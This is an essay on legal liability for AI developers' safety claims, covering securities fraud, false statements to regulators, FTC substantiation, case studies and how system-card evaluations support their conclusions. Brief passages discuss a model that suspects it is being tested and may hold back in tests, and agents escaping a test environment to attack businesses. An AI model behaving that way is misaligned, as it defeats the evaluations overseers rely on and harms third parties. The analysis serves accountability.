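The safe harbour covers forecasts of revenue, management's plans for future operations and products, and the assumptions behind them. Larch may be protected if it says it plans to add a cybersecurity filter next year, but not if it says a filter already blocks 99% of attacks, because that describes the present. One sentence can contain both kinds of statement, as in "our filters work well and will keep pace with our models", where only the second half is a prediction.

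The Act's protection for predictions does not cover those a company makes in connection with an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. The predictions in Anthropic's November 2026 prospectus therefore lack this protection. There is good reason to be stricter with new companies, because they have no history of public forecasts that investors can compare with results. Predictions that a company makes once it is listed and filing regular reports can qualify for protection. Because courts read statements in context, a company going public can still argue that specific warnings made its predictions less misleading, but it cannot rely on the Act.

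Two recent ideas for safe harbours address other problems. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) reports that the SEC wants to let companies publish more ordinary business information around the time of an offering without breaking the rules against promoting shares too early. That could make it easier to publish a system card shortly before a share sale, but would not excuse a misleading one. Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, reports that the SEC's chairman has suggested protecting listed companies from lawsuits over failing to report how highly publicised events affected them. If the SEC adopted this, it might help a developer that said little about how a well-known AI incident affected its business.

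### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 compared

The same sentence can lead to liability under section 11 but not under Rule 10b-5:

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities |
| State of mind | The company can be liable for an honest mistake | Investors must prove scienter: intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
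| Silence about a fact that SEC rules require | Can create liability by itself | Creates liability under 10b-5(b) only if it makes a statement misleading |
| Reliance | Investors generally need not prove it | Investors must prove it, though courts often presume it |
| Loss | The company can reduce damages by proving that something else caused the fall in price | Investors must prove that the deception caused their loss |

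Section 11 claims are much easier for investors to prove because they require neither intent to defraud nor reliance, as Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* notes. But section 11 covers only the registration statement, and only people who can show they bought shares registered under it can sue. A claim in a system card falls outside section 11 unless the registration statement repeats or incorporates it. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care.

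Scienter is usually the hardest part of a Rule 10b-5 claim to establish. Investors must describe facts in their complaint that strongly suggest it, before they can demand the company's internal records. Whether a case about safety testing proceeds can therefore depend on leaked emails or accounts from former employees.

Reliance would be even harder to prove if each of thousands of shareholders had to show that they had read the system card. *Basic* solved this problem by letting courts presume reliance. In a well-developed market, the share price reflects most public information, so anyone who buys at that price relies indirectly on what the company has said. The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that traders already knew the truth and the false statement never affected the price. Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, objected that judges lacked the expertise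 to turn an economic theory into law. The presumption is also hard to use for shares sold in an initial public offering, because they don't yet have a developed market.

### One sentence, with different facts left out

Suppose Larch is going public and its registration statement says, "We tested the model extensively and judge catastrophic risk to be very low." Larch spent three months running 40 tests on the version it released, covering every danger in its framework. Qualified staff reviewed the results and sincerely agreed with the conclusion. On these facts, the sentence is accurate and has a sound basis. The claim about testing is factual, though "extensively" is vague, and the judgment about risk is an opinion. Each example below changes one of these facts, and Larch does not disclose the changed fact.

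Suppose Larch tested the model for only one afternoon, with 100 multiple-choice questions. Its lawyers could argue that "extensively" is puffery because nobody can say exactly how much testing is extensive. But no reasonable reader would call one afternoon of testing for a catastrophic risk extensive, so a court could treat the claim as false. Investors would not have to prove intent under Section 11, but under Rule 10b-5 they would have to show that whoever approved the sentence knew how little testing there had been or recklessly ignored it.

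If the testing was thorough but Larch's leaders privately thought the risk was high, the opinion is insincere. An earlier Supreme Court ruling, *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), suggests that investors would also have to show that the opinion was wrong, meaning that the risk was not very low. That could be difficult if no disaster had happened.

Larch might instead have tested an early version of the model and released a later one that can search the web and run code. Larch wrote that it tested "the model", which readers would take to mean the one they can use. If the new tools make the model much more dangerous, that claim is a material false statement within an opinion about risk. If the two versions differ only in how politely they answer, the same mistake probably isn't material.

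Suppose that none of the 40 tests covered biological weapons. It would still be literally true that Larch tested the model extensively. But its conclusion is about catastrophic risk in general, so readers would expect the tests to have covered one of the best-known ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The statement about testing is therefore a half-truth, and the conclusion is an opinion that omits an important fact about its basis. Investors would have a strong claim under section 11.

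If Larch left out biology by accident, its liability could depend on its state of mind. For example, the head of safety may have misread a spreadsheet and honestly believed that another team had run those tests. Larch could still be liable under section 11, but under Rule 10b-5 it would have a good defence unless failing to check was reckless.

If the safety team told management that the evidence did not support "very low", and management overruled it, management's opinion might still be sincere. But leaving out the team's view would be like a company saying its conduct is lawful without mentioning that its lawyers advised otherwise. The omission would matter much less if only one of twelve reviewers disagreed. Investors expect some disagreement about a difficult judgement, so Larch would not normally have to report every dissent.

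The same distinction applies to a single bad result. If one of the 40 tests crossed the danger line, and Larch found and corrected a scoring error, the original score probably does not make the opinion misleading. But if Larch reran the test ten times and counted only the one attempt that fell below the line, investors could argue that no reasonable reader would expect a company to reach its conclusion that way.

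Evaluation awareness is a harder case. Suppose that in 30% of the runs the model said it suspected it was being tested. That could make its good behaviour less reassuring, and Larch knew this when it gave its opinion. But if the suspicion appeared only in tests of the model's knowledge, and there was no sign that the model had held back in them, it may have had little effect on the conclusion. A clear discussion of the problem elsewhere in the registration statement would help Larch, since courts read the document as a whole.

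"Very low" can also mislead, because the phrase has no fixed meaning. Suppose Larch uses it internally for any probability up to 2%, and a disaster would cost the company a fifth of its value. Some investors might accept 2% as very low, while others would have assumed one in a million. If Larch had published its scale, the definition would be part of the total mix of information. If only its staff knew the scale, investors could argue that Larch had left out the fact they needed to understand the opinion.

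If Larch left out nothing and a catastrophe happened six months later, the catastrophe would not make the sentence false, because an honest and well-founded opinion can be wrong. A worrying result that came in the day after the registration statement took effect would not make the sentence false under section 11 either. But if Larch repeated the sentence to investors the next month without mentioning the new result, it would be making a new statement, and Rule 10b-5 could apply.

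Larch could also change the sentence to "we expect catastrophic risk to remain very low". This wording is closer to a prediction, but the safe harbour would not protect it in an initial public offering. A year later, specific warnings might help Larch defend the forecast, but they would not help it defend an accompanying claim about past tests.

Finally, suppose Larch deletes the sentence and says nothing about safety testing anywhere, although it never tested for biological weapons. Investors would have no statement to challenge under Rule 10b-5(b). They could still sue under section 11 if an SEC rule required Larch to disclose the lack of testing, for example because it was a known uncertainty reasonably likely to reduce its revenue.

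## How courts and agencies have judged safety claims

Few disputes over a company's safety claims reach a trial. In an investor lawsuit, the company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case before anyone has examined the evidence. The judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. A ruling for the investors lets the case continue but does not show that the company misled anyone. Agencies mostly settle, often without an admission. The best-known cases therefore differ a good deal in what they establish:

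| Company and subject | Who brought the case | How it ended | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy, mine safety | Investors | Judge refused to dismiss; $265 million settlement | The allegations, if true, could amount to fraud |
| Vale, dam stability | SEC | $55.9 million settlement | No ruling on the allegations |
| Boeing, the 737 MAX airliner | SEC | $200 million settlement | SEC findings that Boeing neither admitted nor denied |
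| Tesla, driver assistance | Investors | Dismissed, and dismissed again on appeal | The complaint did not describe a fraud |
| Cruise, robotaxi crash | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and an agreement to defer prosecution | Cruise admitted filing a false report |
| Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado, AI accuracy | Federal Trade Commission | Settlements with orders about future claims | No ruling on the allegations |

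No judge or jury found after a trial that any of these companies had made a misleading safety claim. The cases still show which wording drew legal challenges and what evidence affected the outcomes.

### Massey Energy's injury rate

In January 2006 a fire killed two miners at a West Virginia mine owned by Massey, then the fourth-largest coal producer in the United States. Massey pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges and then tried to convince investors that it had changed. Its main evidence was its "nonfatal days lost" rate. This is the number of injuries that kept someone from normal work for at least a day, per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Massey reported rates of 2.05 for 2007, 1.93 for 2008 and 1.67 for 2009. In a document for investors dated March 22, 2010, it called the 2009 rate its best ever. Two weeks later, an explosion at its Upper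 Big Branch mine killed 29 miners.

That September, Massey told shareholders that the rates were wrong. The corrected figures were 2.63, 2.52 and 2.33. The injury rate had still fallen over two years, but by 11% instead of 19%, and the corrected rate for 2009 was 40% higher than the one investors had read.

Massey blamed lapses in its reporting procedures, but miners gave Congress a different explanation. One testified that the company would "just pay guys to sit in the bathhouse" rather than let them fill in the injury paperwork. A union leader said that Massey offered injured workers light duties to avoid reporting their injuries, although the official definition also counts days of restricted work. Chief executive Don Blankenship's pay depended partly on the injury rate.

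Investors sued Massey Energy under Rule 10b-5, and in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts Pension Reserves Investment Trust v. Massey Energy Company* (2012), Judge Irene Berger of the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss the case. She readily accepted the investors' challenge to Massey's injury rate, because the company's own correction showed that the rate was false and its constant promotion of the rate suggested that it mattered to investors. She also ruled that a company citing this rate had to give "a balanced view" of its safety record, since the rate did not measure compliance with safety rules. According to the investors, inspectors took serious enforcement action at Massey's large underground mines 7.03 times per 1,000 hours of inspection in 2009, compared with a national average of 2.95.

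Massey had also called itself "a recognized industry leader in safety". The company argued that this was puffery, but Berger thought its truth could be tested. The investors alleged that Massey had the worst fatality rate in the country. Massey had told investors that safe mines were profitable mines, which made it harder to argue that they would ignore its safety claims. Berger let the investors challenge even the slogan that safety was "job one every day".

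Other judges have been stricter. Investors sued Peabody, another coal company, over its general safety practices, a fire at one of its mines, and its forecasts of when that mine would reopen. According to the Southern District of New York (2022), they complained that Peabody had given unrealistically short timelines before disclosing that its most profitable mine would produce no coal for at least three years. Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* reports that the judge let only the claims about the fire continue. The fire was a specific event, so investors could compare what Peabody said about it with what had happened.

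Massey warned investors in its annual filings that safety violations "occur from time to time". Upper Big Branch had received more than 500 citations in the year before the explosion, and inspectors had shut down parts of it 54 times in 2009. Berger also found this warning inconsistent with that record.

Massey replied that anyone could have looked up its violations on the regulator's website. This defence can succeed only if the truth reached investors with enough force to correct the false impression, and Berger would not decide that without evidence. Investors also could not have learned from the website about one of the most damaging allegations, that Massey's guards warned mine managers whenever an inspector arrived. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that the mine regulator later found that managers had kept two sets of inspection books, an accurate one for themselves and a sanitised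 one to mislead inspectors.

The case settled for $265 million in cash, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), a summary by Labaton, a law firm that represented the investors. In the criminal case, a jury convicted Blankenship in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, but acquitted him of the charges about false statements to the SEC and investors. The government had to prove those charges beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the investors faced.

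### Vale's stability certificates

In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Its owner, Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, had assured investors in its sustainability reports that all of its dams were certified as stable. The SEC alleged that the dam had for years failed to meet internationally recognised safety standards, and that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates (*Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023).

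Vale's statement may have been literally true, because the certificates existed. But a reader would take "certified as stable" to mean that a competent engineer had examined the dam and sincerely judged it stable. If Vale knew that the certificate for Brumadinho had no sound basis, as the SEC alleged, citing it was worse than saying nothing, because it gave readers false reassurance. Vale had also hired the firms that signed the certificates, and much outside checking shares this weakness.

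Making the claims in sustainability reports, which are not formal financial filings, did not protect Vale from the case. Its securities traded in New York, and the SEC alleged that it had raised more than $1 billion in American debt markets while concealing the danger.

Vale agreed to pay a penalty of $25 million and another $30.9 million in profits and interest. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the certificates were fraudulent or what Vale's managers had known about them.

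### Boeing's assurances after two crashes

The order in the Boeing case sets out in unusual detail what the company knew when it made each statement. The 737 MAX had a software system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. In October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the system. The following month, Boeing's internal safety board concluded that MCAS was an "airplane safety issue" that the company had to fix. Boeing's engineers decided to redesign it, though they thought the fleet could keep flying in the meantime. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, reached similar conclusions but wanted the redesign sooner.

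Boeing was drafting a press release at the same time, and some early drafts mentioned the planned software update, according to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022). The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who knew of the safety board's conclusion, suggested removing that passage. Boeing did not mention MCAS in the published version. It drew on an Indonesian government report to suggest that pilot error and poor maintenance had contributed to the crash, and assured readers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing's share price, which had fallen by more than 11%, rose by 4.8% after the release.

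The context made the sentence more than a slogan, because Boeing published it a month after a fatal crash, in answer to passengers and airlines who wanted to know whether the plane was safe. Boeing might have argued that the sentence was an honest opinion, since its own engineers and the regulator had let the planes keep flying. The SEC's case was that nobody should have given such an assurance without mentioning the safety issue and the redesign, so it did not have to prove that the MAX was less safe than other planes.

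A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the number of deaths in the two crashes to 346. Boeing had by then reviewed the plane's certification and concluded that the company had followed the rules, but it found gaps in the records, including no written reason for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing's lawyers had also found an old message in which an employee said he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about the system. Muilenburg had seen the message and called it concerning, but in April he told analysts that there had been "no surprise or gap" in the certification process.

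The SEC (2022) fined Boeing $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million. It accused them of negligence, which is easier to prove than the scienter that investors must show under Rule 10b-5. The order described a "failure to exercise reasonable care", according to NYU Law's database of SEC cases. Courts generally do not let investors sue under the two provisions the SEC relied on. A company can therefore owe a large penalty for a careless safety claim that would not support a fraud suit by its shareholders.

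### Why Tesla's investors lost

Tesla sells driver-assistance software under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Investors alleged that between 2019 and 2023 the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, misled them about how safe the technology was, what it could do, and when it would drive without human help. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the investors described the technology as "plagued with safety issues" and that a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed their suit in September 2024. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025).

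The investors took Musk's statements about safety to mean that the car drove more safely than a person. The judges thought he had made a narrower claim, that a driver is safer with the technology than without it, because Tesla said the system needed "a fully attentive driver". The investors' evidence of technical faults and frequent driver takeovers did not disprove that claim, since a driver who takes over often may still crash less than one without any assistance. To prove it false, they would have needed to compare crashes among attentive drivers with and without the software.

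Musk had also described the technology as "capable of zero intervention drives". The court did not take this to mean that the car could always drive itself, since Musk had said he still had to intervene. The word "capable" helped him, because one trip without an intervention would arguably make the sentence true. Developers often write that a model "can" do something, which readers can easily mistake for a claim that it does so reliably.

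At least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them. Their best documents were letters Tesla wrote to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020 and March 2021. Those letters could not show that his earlier predictions were false when he made them. They also did not directly contradict him, since Tesla had told the regulator that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

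The investors also failed to show that Musk had meant to deceive anyone. He had said he was deeply involved in the engineering, but the investors could not identify anything he had learned there that contradicted his statements. Two former employees described what they had seen but could only guess at what Musk knew. His share sales were weak evidence of fraud, because he sold after the disclosures that the investors said had revealed the truth, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. Tesla had also warned repeatedly that the work might take longer than planned.

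The ruling is unpublished, so other courts do not have to follow it. The judges declined to reconsider it, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

The decision did not establish that Tesla had described its cars accurately. In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), a Northern District of California lawsuit over a fatal crash, another federal judge found it plausible that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. He let the misrepresentation claims continue but rejected a claim that Tesla had concealed information. Two weeks after the appeal ruling, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla had used misleading names for its driver-assistance features. The department only had to show that the marketing was misleading, so it did not need evidence about Musk's state of mind.

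### The importance of dated internal records

Massey, Vale and Boeing all made safety claims that someone could check against a record. Massey gave a number, Vale cited certificates, and Boeing denied there had been a gap in a particular process. Much of what Musk said was hopeful and qualified, so the court could interpret it in a way that was not false. Exact wording mattered less when an agency brought the case. Boeing's phrase "as safe as any airplane" is no more precise than some of Musk's claims, but the SEC had a record of what Boeing knew and what it had cut from the draft.

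The main difference between the two cases is that Boeing's record predated the press release. Its safety board had already reached its conclusion when Muilenburg approved the text, while Tesla's investors mostly had later letters and general accounts of the chief executive's interest in engineering. In a dispute over a system card, an email the testing team sent before publication would probably be stronger evidence than an accident a year later.

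Access to such records depends partly on luck and legal power. Massey's practices came to light because an explosion led to criminal investigations and congressional hearings. The SEC can demand documents before it accuses anyone, but investors usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can, so a company with equally damaging records could win because nobody outside has seen them. Tesla's victory is therefore weaker evidence about its conduct than the SEC's order is about Boeing's, even though a court decided the Tesla case and Boeing settled.

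### Lying to the federal government

The message about lying to regulators referred to the FAA. Two Boeing employees had told the agency that MCAS would operate only at high speeds, in conditions that an airline pilot was unlikely to meet. This was true at the time, but Boeing later widened the range of speeds and the employees did not correct their statement. After learning of the change, they reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from a report on the grounds that it was so unlikely to operate.

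Boeing paid $2.5 billion in 2021 to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. But in March 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the pilot who had written the message, of defrauding the airlines that bought the plane. Companies often settle cases that prosecutors could not have won against an individual, so the size of Boeing's payment is weak evidence of what a jury would have decided.

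Section 1001 of Title 18 of the United States Code is the general law against lying to federal officials. It covers statements to federal agencies even if they were voluntary and not made under oath. An individual can go to prison for up to five years. A company normally faces a fine of up to $500,000, or more if the gain or loss was large.

Section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement. "Material" has a different meaning here than in securities law. A statement is material if it was capable of influencing the agency's decision, even if it didn't influence it. A false safety report could therefore be material even if the official who read it never believed it.

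It is also a crime to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but silence counts only if the person had a duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court held that this duty must come from a specific requirement, such as one in a statute, a regulation or a government form. David Safavian, a senior official at the agency that manages federal property, had asked its ethics lawyers whether he could accept a place on a golfing trip from the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, but did not tell them that Abramoff was interested in property the agency controlled. Prosecutors argued that anyone who asks for ethics advice has to give all the relevant facts. The court rejected this argument and overturned his convictions for concealment.

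A half-truth can fall outside both offences. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a similar law about false statements to banks and their regulators. Patrick Thompson had taken three loans totalling $219,000 and allegedly told a company collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, which was the amount of the first loan. The Court held unanimously that the law does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether his statement was false. Courts may well read "materially false" in section 1001 the same way.

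Larch would therefore probably not violate section 1001 if it voluntarily told a federal agency that its model had passed the March shutdown test but didn't mention the April failure. But if a regulation required Larch to submit all its shutdown results, leaving out the April test could be concealment, and certifying the report as complete would be a false statement. So whether an omission is a crime can depend on how the agency words its question. Section 1001 does not normally cover reports to a state, so a false filing with California's Office of Emergency Services would fall under state law.

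### The Cruise crash report

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a specific duty to report serious crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA had required companies that test self-driving cars to report them in writing, with the first report due within a day.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a report the company later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

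Cruise met several groups of officials that day, including staff from NHTSA and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Its employees played a video of the crash and planned to rely on it instead of describing what happened. The internet connection was poor, and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Reporters received a video that ended before the dragging began.

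The written report was the easiest of these for prosecutors to use. People could dispute whether officials had seen the whole video, but anyone could read the report and see what was missing. NHTSA had asked for a description of the crash, and a reader would assume the description included the worst thing the car had done. The omission was also directly relevant to NHTSA's decision, because driving off with a person underneath is a different and more alarming fault than failing to avoid someone thrown in front of the car, when it may have had no time to react.

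Prosecutors charged Cruise under section 1519 rather than section 1001. Section 1519 covers false records made to obstruct or influence a federal investigation and has a maximum prison sentence of 20 years. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation. It paid $500,000 and entered into a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government drops the charge if the company keeps to the terms. Cruise's admission went further than the earlier findings of Quinn Emanuel, which had blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators but had not found that employees deliberately set out to mislead officials.

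Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it paid a state regulator $112,500. These amounts were small for a company that General Motors had funded with billions of dollars. Cruise suffered far more when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits on October 24, 2023. The department said one reason was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

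### Claims made without enough evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against a company that had too little basis for a claim, whereas the SEC and federal prosecutors had to show that something was wrong with the claim itself. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. Evidence gathered afterwards does not cure the violation, even if the claim turns out to be true.

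How much evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. If it says that "independent tests prove" something, it must have those tests. When a claim does not mention specific evidence, the FTC weighs factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting better evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. The company must be able to support each meaning that a reasonable customer would take from its words, so a vague claim gives it little protection. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

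This rule would have changed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI's position was harder to disprove because there was no definitive test for autonomy. If a company told customers that its model could not work independently, the FTC would have to prove only that the company's tests were too weak to support the claim, not that the model could work independently.

Three cases show how the agency applies the rule to AI. Evolv sold weapons scanners to schools and claimed that its AI would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the scanners had missed weapons and flagged children's laptops and binders. In one school, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Evolv settled without paying a fine but had to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

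IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, claimed that its product had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC's complaint in December 2024, the training images came from only about 100,000 people, and tests by NIST had found error rates that varied with people's sex and place of birth. Even a small gender or racial difference in error rates would contradict a claim of zero bias. A claim of low bias would have been harder to disprove, but IntelliVision would still have needed tests to support it.

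Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance. Workado had told customers it developed the tool using a wide range of writing, including blog posts, but the FTC said the underlying model was suited only to academic work. Even a genuine score of 98% on essays would not have supported a claim about text in general, and Larch's multiple-choice test has the same weakness.

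All three companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence. The orders mostly forbid the companies from making similar claims without reliable tests. A company that breaks an FTC order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but the agency usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim. The rule is therefore more useful for stopping unsupported claims than for punishing them.

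The FTC brought these cases under both Democratic and Republican leadership, which suggests that the rule does not depend much on the party in power. But the cases concerned people who had paid for a product that might not work. It is less certain how the agency would treat a claim about catastrophic risk, where most of the potential victims are not customers. A developer could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a sentence about biological weapons. The FTC could reply that it presumes safety claims matter to buyers, and that businesses building on a model have good reason to read them.

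### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

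Unfairness and deception are separate violations. A practice can be unfair because it causes substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid, even if the company never said anything false. The FTC might argue that letting agents escape from a test environment was unfair to the businesses the agents attacked. To show deception, it would need to identify something the AI companies told customers about their safeguards.

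By mid-October the agency had moved beyond preliminary questions and subpoenaed both companies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The subpoenas sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and the companies' statements about privacy. Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies advertised with what their staff knew at the time, which Tesla's investors had been unable to do. The FTC also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other AI companies, according to an unnamed source.

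The FTC can investigate a company without accusing it of breaking the law. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. Eight state attorneys general, however, sued OpenAI the day before Engadget reported the subpoenas, alleging that it had violated consumer protection laws.

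## What a published evaluation must disclose to support its conclusion

Investigators could show what Boeing and Cruise had left out because they had the companies' internal records. Someone reading a system card usually has only the card, so the best way to read it is to check whether each step of its argument supports the next.

Larch's model answered 58 of 100 questions correctly, and Larch concludes that the model cannot guide an untrained person through a dangerous procedure. The score supports that conclusion only if Larch tested the model it released, used tasks that resemble the danger, tried hard to bring out the model's best performance, and scored the answers properly. The model must also have behaved in the test as it would in use, and Larch must have set its threshold for danger before it saw the score. If the conclusion relies on filters or other safeguards, Larch must have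 tested the ones that will apply to its customers.

If one of these seven steps fails, the others cannot make up for it. Even if each step independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold would be only about 48%. A failed step leaves the reader without a good reason to think the model is safe, though it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

### The tested model and the released one

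Developers often test several versions of a model during training. Readers could reverse their conclusion if they learned that the released version had extra training or new tools that let it do things the tested version could not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities that would require developers to name the exact version they tested.

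A model's name may not identify the version that was tested, because companies keep updating models after release. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the card's scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it scored at launch. Someone comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, may therefore be using scores from a later version of Sol than the one customers first received.

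The software around a model can also change. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the card covering "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that only answers questions, so results for the model alone may not apply to the agent.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how much such software, known as a scaffold, can affect a safety score. One of the four arrangements it compared, called map-reduce, splits a task into pieces, has the model handle each piece separately, and combines the results. Under map-reduce, safety rates on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, were 1 to 38 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Because the drop varies so much, readers cannot subtract a standard amount from a score that a company obtained without a scaffold. TruthfulQA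 has little to do with weapons or hacking, so the effect on a finding about catastrophic risk could be larger or smaller.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes like these can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired once an assumption no longer holds. A developer could do the same in a system card, for example by writing that its conclusion applies only while the model has no access to laboratory equipment.

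### Whether the tasks resemble the danger

Readers can judge whether an evaluation supports its conclusion only if they know what the company asked the model to do. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, pointed out that readers could not tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for reasoning and planning. A model that only recalls facts may add little to what a library offers, while one that can plan the work is more worrying. Reed et al. suggested publishing one sample question with sensitive details, such as the name of the pathogen, blacked out.

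The format of the answers can matter as much as their subject. In April 2025, OpenAI published its o3 model's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at this kind of work. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version that requires finding every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the single-answer version may have been too easy to separate them.

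OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out. So OpenAI did not hide anything, but few readers could have known how much the format mattered. OpenAI was more helpful about another laboratory test in the same card, where it explained that it replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

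Some tests make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI built part of Astra's safety testing around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, and it cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. Without that explanation, readers could greatly overestimate how often the model gives unsafe answers.

### Whether anyone got the model's best performance

A low score may result from a weak attempt to elicit the model's abilities. Scores can depend on how the testers word their instructions, what tools they provide, how many attempts they allow, and how much computing power the model may use on each answer. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 card that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". To argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability, a company must also give reasons to believe that its best attempt to elicit that ability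 came close to the model's limit.

None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave full details of elicitation, possibly because the developers feared helping attackers or revealing commercially valuable methods. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer with these concerns show the details to an independent party, which can then state publicly whether the testing followed best practice.

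A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also score low on a weapons test because it declines questions it could answer. If a card doesn't disclose that the model refused half the questions, readers will mistake refusal for inability, and the model's actual ability matters once someone finds a way around the refusals. OpenAI counts Astra's refusals in these tests as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

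### What zero successes can show

Suppose Larch replaces its multiple-choice questions with a realistic exercise in which the model must talk a simulated novice through the procedure. Larch runs it 50 times, and the model fails every time. These failures do not establish that the model cannot do the task.

If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails 50 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^50. With a success rate of 1%, it would still fail all 50 about 61% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

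(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Larch can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5.8%. The true rate may be zero, but 50 trials cannot establish that. Someone who wants to make a weapon can also try more than once. At a rate of 5.8%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.058)^20, or about 70%.

More trials help, but ruling out rare successes takes a lot of them:

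| Trials, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

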